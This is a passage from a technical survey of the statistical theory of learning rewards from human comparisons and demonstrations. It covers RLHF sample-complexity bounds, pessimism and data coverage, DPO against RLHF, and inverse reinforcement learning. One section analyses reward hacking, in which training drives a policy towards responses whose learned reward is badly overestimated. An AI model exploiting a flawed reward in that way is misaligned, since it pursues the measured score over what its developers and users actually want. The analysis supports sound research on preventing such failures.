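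This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' proof that accurate estimation is impossible when scores are unbounded, because Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO only has to find a policy with a small suboptimality gap. It can do that without learning whether a terrible answer is 8 or 12 units worse than a good one. The guarantee also assumes that people can judge new responses throughout training, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the best policy is not too far from the starting model. The main theorem assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is linear in known features, but an appendix extends the result to more general models.

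The experiments give modest support. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model standing in for human judges. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, against 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a baseline without deliberate exploration. A separate test of the opponent's role is more informative. A model trained with the starting model as its constant opponent beat the starting model 89% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with both responses drawn from the latest policy. The win rates barely differ, but Chen and colleagues report a substantial difference in average reward. As their theory predicts, a win rate against a weak opponent soon stops showing improvement.

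The exponential remains in some later work. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also measure success by win rates. Their method adds a bonus for kinds of response that past comparisons have covered poorly, and the bonus depends on a margin of error for each reward gap. That margin contains the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic curve, so it grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. In practice they replace the theoretical margin with one scaled to the data. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the dependence without removing it. Its bound is of order $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is the factor that comes from the flatness of the choice curve. An earlier method needed $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$. If $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest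 slope, the newer bound is smaller by a factor of 22,000 when the rewards have a range of 10.

The November 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues gives a guarantee for learning from comparisons during training that still contains the factor $\exp(2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta)$. Here $r_{\max}$ limits the length of the weight vector, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the starting model. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is already about 163,000. It multiplies the total reward lost during training, so the number of comparisons needed scales with its square.

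Asking people for numerical ratings as well as choices can also remove the exponential. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives a bound for such data in which the number of data points grows with the smaller of $e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2$ and $R_{\max}^2+V$, where $V$ is a term introduced by the ratings. At a range of 10, these are about 2.2 million and $100+V$. Shah and colleagues had found that the errors from scores and from comparisons shrink at the same rate as data accumulate, differing only in the constant. That constant can be enormous when most choices are obvious, because a rating can still show how much better one response is when people would almost always choose it.

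## When a well-estimated reward still gives a bad policy

Lemma 3.1 bounds the average error over the pairs that people compared. But a policy chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, so it is more likely to choose responses whose rewards are overestimated.

### The cost of picking the highest estimate

Suppose a system must choose among 1,000 responses worth 0 and one response worth 1. Its estimate of each reward is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so one of the worthless responses gets an estimate of about 1.6. The good response gets the highest estimate only about one time in eight. With ten worthless responses instead of 1,000, it gets the highest estimate about two times in three. The estimates are equally accurate in both cases, but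 having more worthless responses makes it more likely that at least one is overestimated enough to be chosen.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking in similar terms. Developers fit the reward model to one distribution of prompts and responses, and training then moves the policy to another. A reward model that predicts well on the first distribution may predict poorly on the second, and training pushes the policy towards responses whose reward the model greatly overestimates. The review lists the size of this effect among the field's most important open problems.

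### Four answers and one unlucky comparison

In the example above, the harm came from having many options. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.9 that four options are enough to cause harm, even with unlimited comparisons, if those comparisons are badly distributed.

To make their numbers concrete, suppose a chatbot has one prompt and four possible answers, A, B, C and D, each described by three features. The first feature marks answers that invent a citation and has a true weight of −1. The second marks answers that open with a greeting and has a true weight of 0.1. The third is zero for every answer and is there only to satisfy a technical condition. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between A and B, one is between B and C, and none include D.

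| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate after an unlucky vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented citation, greeting | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.46 |
| B: invented citation | (1, 0) | −1 | about 1.36 |
| C: neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D: greeting | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The best answer is D. The comparisons between A and B measure the weight of a greeting, and with enough of them the estimate settles at 0.1. Only the comparison between B and C measures the weight of an invented citation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller prefers B in that comparison 27% of the time. When this happens, the data contain no evidence against invented citations. Maximum likelihood then makes their weight as large as the limit on the length of the weight vector allows, about 1.36 here.

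A greedy policy, which takes the answer with the highest estimate, then picks A and loses 1.0 compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because B is still compared with C only once. As $n$ grows, the expected loss approaches about 0.27. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the loss for every $n$ above 1. The printed proof covers only $n$ above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller $n$. After an unlucky vote, the greedy policy could avoid A and B only if A beat B in more than 80% of their comparisons. The probability of that is about 2% at most, because A is expected to win only 52.5% of them.

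Meanwhile, the estimate keeps improving by the measure in Lemma 3.1. The weight for invented citations is off by 2.36, but only one comparison in $n$ involves it, so it adds $2.36^2/n$ to the average squared error, or 0.011 at $n=500$.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with $n$ from 10 to 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. The data-weighted error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrank as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy stayed bad. A second policy, which differed only in how it used the same estimated weights, had a loss that shrank towards zero.

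### How low the average error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the general problem, which they call an error-regret mismatch (regret is another name for the suboptimality gap). They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every action in every state some probability, but that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can lead to a bad policy.

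A short argument for a single prompt shows how both can be true. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the estimated rewards over the answers in the data, and let $p_{\min}$ be the share of the data that the rarest answer makes up. If the greedy policy picks the wrong answer, its loss is at most the error on that answer plus the error on the best one. Each of these errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least $p_{\min}$, so

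$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

If every answer makes up at least 1% of the data, an average error of 0.005 limits the greedy policy's regret to 0.5. But suppose an answer makes up only 0.1% of the data and its true reward is 5 below the best answer's. Overestimating that reward by just over 5 adds about 0.005 to the average error, and the greedy policy then picks that answer.

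This problem is especially hard to avoid for chatbots, because each prompt has an enormous number of possible answers. If a prompt has a trillion bad answers, at least one of them makes up no more than a trillionth of the data, whatever the data distribution. To rule out that answer, the average error would have to be about a trillionth too. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does. These are worst-case results, so they prove that a harmful reward function can fit the data, but not that training will find one. In the four-answer example, however, one unlucky vote was enough for training to find one.

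Which errors enter the average also matters. An error shared by all answers to a prompt is harmless by itself but can do damage indirectly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study numerical ratings that contain such an error, as when raters mark every answer to a hard question down. A model fitted directly to the ratings may match the shared error more closely by estimating the differences between answers less accurately. They give a case where this leads to a bad policy however much data there is, while the regret of a model fitted to differences between ratings shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of ratings. Fitting differences is not always better, because for linear rewards it can make the estimates noisier.

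Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy is an even weaker guide than the average error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, training with a reward model at the first level can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with one at the second, even when the first model is more accurate. The slow model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy currently produces. It can rank every pair correctly, but the training algorithm learns from differences in score, and tiny differences barely change the policy.

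Experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) support this. Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test set, correlated negatively with the quality of the language models they produced. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better predictor, especially when the measure accounted for how much harm each ranking error would do.

### Scoring policies by their lowest plausible reward

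The second policy in Zhu and colleagues' simulation uses pessimism. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the data, then takes the policy with the highest score. Lemma 3.1 supplies the set of plausible weights, which contains every $\theta$ within a distance $f$ of the estimate, where $f$ is the square root of the lemma's bound on the squared error. Since the distance is data-weighted, the set is narrow in directions that many comparisons probe and wide in the others. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and $v$ the features of a baseline response. The pessimistic score is

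$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

The first term is the estimated advantage over the baseline. The second is a penalty that grows with how poorly the comparisons measure that advantage. (If the data leave some directions entirely unprobed, the algorithm adds a small constant to $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ so that the inverse exists.)

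If C is the baseline in the four-answer example, its score is exactly 0. As long as the true weights are in the plausible set, no answer's score can exceed its true advantage over C, so A scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1. The policy then picks C or D and loses at most 0.1, even after an unlucky vote. Once the comparisons of A with B give a good enough estimate of the greeting weight, D scores above 0, so the policy picks D and loses nothing.

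The general guarantee, Theorem 3.2, follows from three inequalities. If the true weights are in the plausible set, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least the best policy's pessimistic score, because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest such score. The best policy's pessimistic score is below its true reward by at most twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best policy, however uncertain the rewards of the other policies are.

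The size of the penalty depends on the coverage coefficient. With a baseline of zero, this is

$$\Lambda=\big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}\big\|,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. The theorem then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

If the best policy relies on a single feature, and only 1% of comparisons vary that feature, each by one unit, $\Lambda$ is 10. If every comparison varied it by one unit, $\Lambda$ would be 1. Because the loss is proportional to $\Lambda/\sqrt n$, reaching the same loss takes a hundred times as many comparisons when $\Lambda$ is 10 as when it is 1. In the four-answer example, $\Lambda$ is about 1, because nearly every comparison measures the greeting weight. The same quantity for A would be about $\sqrt n$, so the penalty on A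 never shrinks.

A greedy policy has no such protection, and its guarantee depends on good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. Lee and colleagues find the same difference between greedy and pessimistic policies in their setting. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the greedy requirement all-policy coverage and the pessimistic one single-policy coverage. In its example with a few options, the pessimistic learner doesn't find the best option, but its loss is limited by the uncertainty about that option. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic guarantee still applies relative to any policy they cover well.

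Pessimism keeps a system from leaving its baseline without good evidence, so it can get stuck with a bad baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline. In their example that would be B, which appears in every comparison. The comparisons measure A's advantage over B very well, but the evidence that C or D beats B comes from a single vote. With the penalty from the theorem, the pessimistic policy would stay with A or B every time and lose at least 1.0, whereas the greedy policy loses that much only about 27% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because with B as the baseline, the coverage coefficient for D is about $\sqrt n$ and the bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows.

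The theoretical penalty is also too large for practical use. With the lemma's constant $C$ set to 1, a 5% chance of failure and the version of $\gamma$ that the proof supports, $f$ falls below 0.1 only after about 50 million comparisons. Until then, a policy with C as its baseline would typically stay with C. For the loss to fall within 500 comparisons, as it does in the simulation, the penalty must therefore be much smaller than this calculation gives.

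For neural networks, the plausible set has no simple formula, so developers use approximations. OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for moving away from its starting model. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for this penalty, because the data cover roughly the responses that the starting model usually gives. Pessimism is harder still when labellers judge single steps by their long-run value $Q$, a case that Zhu and colleagues leave open. The comparisons then give bounds on each action's value under the best policy, but the algorithm requires bounds for every policy it evaluates.

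### Why a better algorithm cannot replace coverage

Pessimism reduces the coverage that a learner needs, but not to nothing. Theorem 3.10 considers all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$. It states that for any method, there is a problem in this class on which the loss is at least a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

provided that $d$ is above 6, $\Lambda$ is at least 2 and $n$ is at least of order $d\Lambda^2$. For a fixed reward range, this matches the guarantee for pessimism up to a constant factor.

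The proof builds many reward functions that look almost alike in the data but have different best answers. There are $d/3$ prompts with three possible answers each. The third answer always has a reward of 0, and the second has a small fixed reward. The first is either better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta$. Whether it is better or worse can differ from prompt to prompt, so there are $2^{d/3}$ possible reward functions. The dataset mostly compares the second answer with the third, which gives no information about the first. Only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the first answer.

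With 100 prompts (so $d=300$), a million comparisons and $\Lambda=10$, each prompt has 10,000 comparisons, but only 200 of them involve the first answer. This gives a standard error of about 0.14 for that answer's reward. If $\Delta=0.1$, the two possible rewards for the first answer are 0.2 apart, and even the best rule for telling them apart will choose the wrong answer for about a quarter of the prompts. Each mistake lowers the reward by 0.1, so the average loss is about 0.024.

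A larger $\Delta$ would be easier to detect, and mistakes would lose less reward if it were smaller, so the worst case is a $\Delta$ about as large as the noise. The noise is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, because each prompt has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ relevant comparisons. Assouad's lemma makes the last step rigorous by showing that a method that can't reliably get each prompt right must make mistakes on a constant share of them, however it combines the data.

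No algorithm can get information about the first answer from comparisons that don't involve it. But if half of the million comparisons involved the first answer instead of 2%, the same rule would make fewer than one mistake in a thousand prompts. The lower bound therefore applies to a fixed dataset, and people who can still choose which pairs to compare are not limited by its $\Lambda$. The bound is also a worst case. If an answer's features overlap with those of answers that people have compared often, its reward can be easy to estimate even though nobody has judged it, as with D in the earlier example.

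A penalty for moving away from the starting model can make learning faster, but it doesn't remove the need for coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Learning Offline f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* proves that getting the full speed-up from the most common such penalty still requires an amount of data proportional to a coverage coefficient for the best policy.

### Learning the policy directly from comparisons

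If the trouble starts when a policy maximises an estimated reward, it might seem safer not to estimate one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the same objective as RLHF, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model $\mu$. For the policy $\pi$ that maximises this objective, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

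$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so DPO can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm and find the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. DPO still estimates a reward, but implicitly, through the policy's weights.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the amounts of data the two methods need. They assume a linear reward with $d_R$ weights and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They also assume that each method finds the exact optimum of its training objective. Leaving out coverage and the reward range, the bounds on the loss are of order

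$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+D,\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+D,$$

where $D$ is the cost of staying near the starting model and can differ between the methods. It is at most $\beta$ times the divergence of the best policy from the starting model.

The number of reward weights determines how much data RLHF needs, and the number of policy weights determines how much DPO needs. These two numbers can be very different in tasks with several steps. The robot vacuum's reward has three weights in any building, but a policy stored as a table of what to do in each of 1,000 rooms has thousands of entries. For chatbots, the two numbers may be close.

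Suppose they both equal 1,000, and $\beta=0.1$. If we ignore $D$ and the unspecified constants, the bounds cross at $n=d/\beta^2$, or 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. With a million, it is 0.032 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude on this basis that DPO does better with large datasets and RLHF with small ones.

However, $D$ can be much larger than these figures. If the best response to each prompt has a probability of one in a thousand under the starting model, the divergence is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ and $D$ can be as large as 0.69. Lowering $\beta$ reduces $D$ without affecting the other term in the RLHF bound, but it increases the other term in the DPO bound. For DPO, Nika and colleagues' best choice is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a bound of the same order. Both bounds then shrink at the same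 rate with more data, and the remaining difference is between $d_R$ and $d_P$.

They also suggest that RLHF does better when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which they consider the usual case for large language models. But rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1. When $n$ is smaller than $d$, both bounds exceed 1 unless the constants are small, and bounds above 1 can't be used to tell which method is better.

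The comparison changes when the model classes are too simple. If every linear reward differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ somewhere, Nika and colleagues' bound for RLHF has an extra term of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ that more data cannot remove. For DPO, the corresponding term can shrink with $\beta$ if the policy class is rich enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that, even with unlimited data, RLHF has the advantage when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy, and DPO has the advantage in the opposite case. When both classes are too simple in the same way, a version of DPO that collects comparisons of fresh responses during training can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO.

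The same paper also gives a case where RLHF needs far less data than DPO, although the reward class and the policy class can both express the truth. The reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward learner that looks for such a sparse solution needs on the order of $k\log d$ comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of $d$. With $k=10$ and $d=4{,}096$, that is roughly 83 against 4,096, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because its policy writes a response piece by piece, and the first choice has to depend on the value of everything that may follow. The policy's weights can then all matter even when only a few of the reward's weights do. This is a constructed problem, so it doesn't predict a fifty-fold saving for chatbots.

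Both RLHF and DPO need data with good coverage. The full bounds in Nika and colleagues' paper multiply the data terms by coefficients for the least-covered direction, in the reward features for RLHF and in the policy features for DPO. Both bounds require coverage of all policies because neither method is pessimistic, and Nika and colleagues note that the penalty for leaving the starting model doesn't remove the problem. *The Importance of Online Data*, however, finds that DPO needs data that cover all possible responses, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the starting model. RLHF generates new responses during training and can use them to measure how far the policy has moved, without new human judgements. DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset, so nothing in its training directly stops the policy from making some other response much more likely.

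## How many demonstrations are enough when the expert is optimal

A system that only has to do as well as the expert may need no more than a few thousand demonstrations, even with thousands of features. Finding every reward that would explain the expert's behaviour can take billions of observations, although few of them have to come from the expert.

### Matching totals

In the robot owner's demonstration, the robot vacuums the kitchen for two steps, never vacuums the hall and moves once. With weights of 3, 1 and 0, the demonstration earns a reward of 6, and so does any other policy with the same totals. If the owner instead valued each step of kitchen vacuuming at 300, the demonstration and the other policy would both earn 600. A learner that reproduces the totals therefore does as well as the owner, even if it never learns the weights.

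Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea. Their tasks have no fixed end, so they discount later steps by $\gamma$ and describe a policy $\pi$ by its expected discounted feature totals,

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

If the reward is linear with weights $\theta$, the policy earns $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The method alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\varepsilon$. The final policy picks one of the policies found at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng say that the method need not recover the expert's reward.

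Demonstrations enter only through the estimate of the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng assume that each of the $d$ features lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute weights sum to at most 1. Their Theorem 2 then says that the policy earns at least the expert's reward minus $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m=\frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

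The logarithm comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, as in the coin example, to all $d$ totals at once. The $d$ in front comes from measuring the error as a Euclidean distance. If each total is off by $\tau$, that distance is $\tau\sqrt d$, so the proof requires each total to be $\sqrt d$ times more accurate, which takes $d$ times the data.

The extra factor of $d$ is unnecessary. Since the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any single total. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a guarantee without it for a different algorithm. They believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that the sharper count also holds for the older algorithm. Their bound uses an accuracy of at most $\varepsilon/3$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the count by nine, so it is smaller than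 Abbeel and Ng's only when there are more than about nine features.

A short argument avoids both factors. If every estimated total is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the expert's policy has a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon/2$ with the estimates. The policy that minimizes the largest mismatch must also be within $\varepsilon/2$ of the estimates, so its totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Hoeffding's inequality then gives Abbeel and Ng's count divided by $d$. The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, a 5% chance of failure and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible reward.

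| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Short argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 | 1,660 |
| 4,096 | 9.8 million | 21,600 | 2,400 |

Increasing the number of features from 10 to 4,096 only doubles the last count. The number of comparisons in Lemma 3.1 grows in proportion to $d$ because they are used to estimate the weights, which feature matching doesn't require.

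In Abbeel and Ng's experiments, far fewer demonstrations were enough. One test used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible reward, Theorem 2 requires about 100,000 demonstrations and the short argument about 1,570. The learned policy came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. In a driving simulator, one two-minute demonstration of each style was enough to reproduce five driving styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng judged those results by eye and by comparing totals, because there was no true reward to score them with.

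### Doing better than a mediocre expert

Abbeel and Ng's theorem also holds when the expert is suboptimal, but a policy that matches a poor expert's totals is just as poor. Syed and Schapire avoid this by assuming that people know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst relative to the expert.

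Suppose a robot's owner absent-mindedly vacuums the hall once, moves to the kitchen and comes straight back. The robot's designer knows only that moving is worth 0 and that vacuuming each room has a weight of at least 0, with the two weights summing to 1. At the start of each run, the robot chooses at random between vacuuming the hall three times (60%) and going to the kitchen to vacuum twice (40%). On average it vacuums the hall 1.8 times and the kitchen 0.8 times, compared with the owner's 1 and 0. Both totals are 0.8 higher and the weights sum to 1, so the robot earns 0.8 more than the owner on average, whatever the weights are.

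The same algorithm works without demonstrations, in which case it finds the policy with the best worst-case reward. It also needs fewer rounds of planning than Abbeel and Ng's, on the order of $\log d$ instead of $d\log d$, which saves computing time but doesn't reduce human effort.

Feature totals are of little use once the environment changes. In the flat with the shut kitchen door, no policy can vacuum the kitchen twice, and the learner can't infer from the totals alone what the owner would want instead. It needs information about the reward itself.

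### Every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues set the harder target of estimating the whole feasible reward set. They start from an explicit formula for its members. A reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has the form

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes }a\text{ in }s\text{ at step }h\}.$$

Here $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ at step $h$, $V_h(s)$ can be any number (but is zero after the last step), and $A_h(s,a)$ is any nonnegative penalty. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping applied to a reward of zero. The penalties ensure that actions the expert doesn't take are no better than the ones it does.

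Under the robot's true reward, $V$ is 6 for the hall at the start, 6 for the kitchen with two steps left and 3 for the hall with two steps left. The reward for moving to the kitchen at the first step is therefore $6-6=0$. The reward for vacuuming the hall is $6-3-A$, which equals the true value of 1 when $A$ is 2, the same gap that appeared earlier in the noisy owner's choice. An optimal owner's demonstration shows only that $A$ isn't negative.

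To write down the set, a learner needs to know which actions the expert takes and where every action leads. Suppose the kitchen door sticks, so that each attempt to go through succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise wastes a step. The hall's reward is still 1 and the reward for moving is still 0. If the owner heads for the kitchen at once and gets through, the kitchen's reward must be at least $1+1/(2q)$. With $q=0.5$ this minimum is 2, but a learner that estimates $q$ as 0.4 will calculate 2.25. The learner knows the owner's choice exactly, so the error comes entirely from its estimate of $q$.

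Metelli and colleagues measure such errors with the Hausdorff distance, which is the formal version of the two-way condition given earlier:

$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty,\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty\Big\}.$$

The distance between two individual rewards, $\|r-\hat r\|_\infty$, is the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. In the example with the sticking door, the true set contains a kitchen reward of 2, and the nearest one in the estimated set is 2.25. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.25.

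This standard is demanding because the learner must be accurate about every reward in the set at once. Meeting it guarantees that, for every reward in the true set, the estimated set contains a reward whose best policy loses at most on the order of $H\varepsilon$ under that true reward.

### Billions of observations, few of them human

Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of queries of order at least

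$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. A simple method matches this up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it tries every action once in every state at every step, records where the action leads and what the expert would do there, and stops when its uncertainty is small enough. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

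The proof uses hard problems in which, in a given state, every action leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, except one that makes the good outcome slightly more likely. The expert always takes some other action. For that to be optimal, a reward function that values the good outcome must give a lower immediate reward for the exceptional action, so the learner has to identify that action. This amounts to picking out one slightly biased coin from several fair ones. The outcome can affect the reward for up to $H$ steps, so a bias of order $\varepsilon/H$ matters, and detecting it takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Repeating this for every action, state and step gives $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. The $S$ in the bracket comes from similar problems in which an action can lead to many different states and the probability of each is slightly altered.

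With 100 states, 4 actions, runs of 12 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.03$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula without constants gives about 7.2 billion queries. Shortening the runs to 10 steps reduces this to about 4.1 billion. With constants included, the lower bound for 12 steps is about 1.5 million queries, while the guarantee for the simple method is in the hundreds of billions. The two bounds match asymptotically but differ here by a factor of several hundred thousand.

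All of this data is for learning the environment, since the theorem assumes that the learner already knows what the expert would do everywhere. Metelli and colleagues separately calculate how much data is needed to learn the expert's choices. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one question per state and step is enough, or 1,200 questions in this example.

An optimal expert may also vary between equally good actions. The learner then has to see each of those actions at least once, but it doesn't have to measure how often the expert takes them, because any action the expert takes is optimal. If the expert takes each of them at least 10% of the time, the lower bound is about 5,000 questions and the guarantee is about 270,000. Neither figure depends on $\varepsilon$. Both grow without limit as the rarest optimal action becomes rarer, because the learner can never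 be sure that it has seen them all.

With known rules or a good simulator, a computer could supply most of the billions. Ordinary recordings of the expert can't replace the 1,200 questions, because some of them involve situations the expert would never get into.

### When a tiny error reverses the conclusion

The guarantee also depends on letting the reward vary freely by state, action and step. Researchers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state, as Abbeel and Ng do in their main analysis. Metelli and colleagues show that this assumption can make the set impossible to estimate reliably, even though it leaves fewer rewards to consider.

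Suppose a robot can leave the hall by either of two doors. The right door leads to the kitchen or to a cupboard with equal probability, and the left door leads to the kitchen 50.1% of the time and to the cupboard otherwise. The owner always uses the left door. If only the room reached matters, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the cupboard. But if the learner estimates the left door's chance of leading to the kitchen at 49.9%, it will conclude from the same behaviour that the cupboard is worth at least as much as the kitchen.

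The true set includes a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the cupboard. The nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both, so the distance between the sets is at least 1. Shrinking the estimation error doesn't reduce this distance unless the learner's estimate for the left door falls on the correct side of 50%. If the reward may also depend on the action, the problem disappears, because adding just 0.002 for using the left door makes the owner's choice optimal under the mistaken estimate.

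This doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which concerns only performance. A robot that uses the left door does as well as the owner no matter what the rooms are worth. But someone who tries to infer the owner's goal from the estimated reward could get it backwards.

Two other common restrictions cause similar problems. Metelli and colleagues give a case where the reward has to be the same at every step and a tiny error moves the set by at least 0.25. If the expert's action has to beat the alternatives by a fixed margin, a small error can leave the estimated set empty.

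Komanduru and Honorio's 2021 lower bound applies to problems with a state-only reward and a fixed margin. As Metelli and colleagues summarise it, identifying a reward takes at least on the order of $S\log S$ recorded runs when there are two actions and runs start in every state equally often. For 100 states, $S\log S$ is about 460, far below the billions above, but the learner's task is easier here because it only has to pick one reward from a finite list.

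### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

In reward-free exploration, the learner finds out the reward only after it has finished exploring, so it has to prepare for every possible reward. This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the reward while it explores. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that reward-free exploration takes at least on the order of $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ trial runs in the worst case. The rate is the same for the feasible reward set, although there Metelli and colleagues count single queries instead of whole runs.

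For one known reward, the $S$ in the bracket disappears. In the example with 100 states and $\delta=0.03$, preparing for every reward takes about 30 times as many runs as preparing for one, ignoring constants. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder here because the reward is unknown while the learner explores. Demonstrations do not change the rate of exploration. The method Lazzati and colleagues propose explores without using the demonstrations and still achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

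Often the learner has only a fixed dataset and can't explore or put questions to the expert. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give algorithms for this setting that rely on pessimism, as reward learning from comparisons does. The data these algorithms need grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the task remains tractable when there are few states, but coverage matters again. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a bound for fixed datasets that is inversely proportional to a coverage term, roughly the probability that a run reaches the rarest situation in the data. The bound is ten times as large if that situation occurs in one run in a thousand rather than one in a hundred. The learner can't find out what actions do in situations missing from the data, however many runs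 it has, so Lazzati and colleagues adapt their definition of success to allow for those gaps.

### One question for every state

The counts so far for the feasible set grow with the number of states, which makes them impractically large for images or text. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth if the reward and the environment are both linear in known features. *Reward Compatibility* shows that, even with this linearity, any method for estimating the feasible set needs to ask the expert at least $S$ questions in the worst case.

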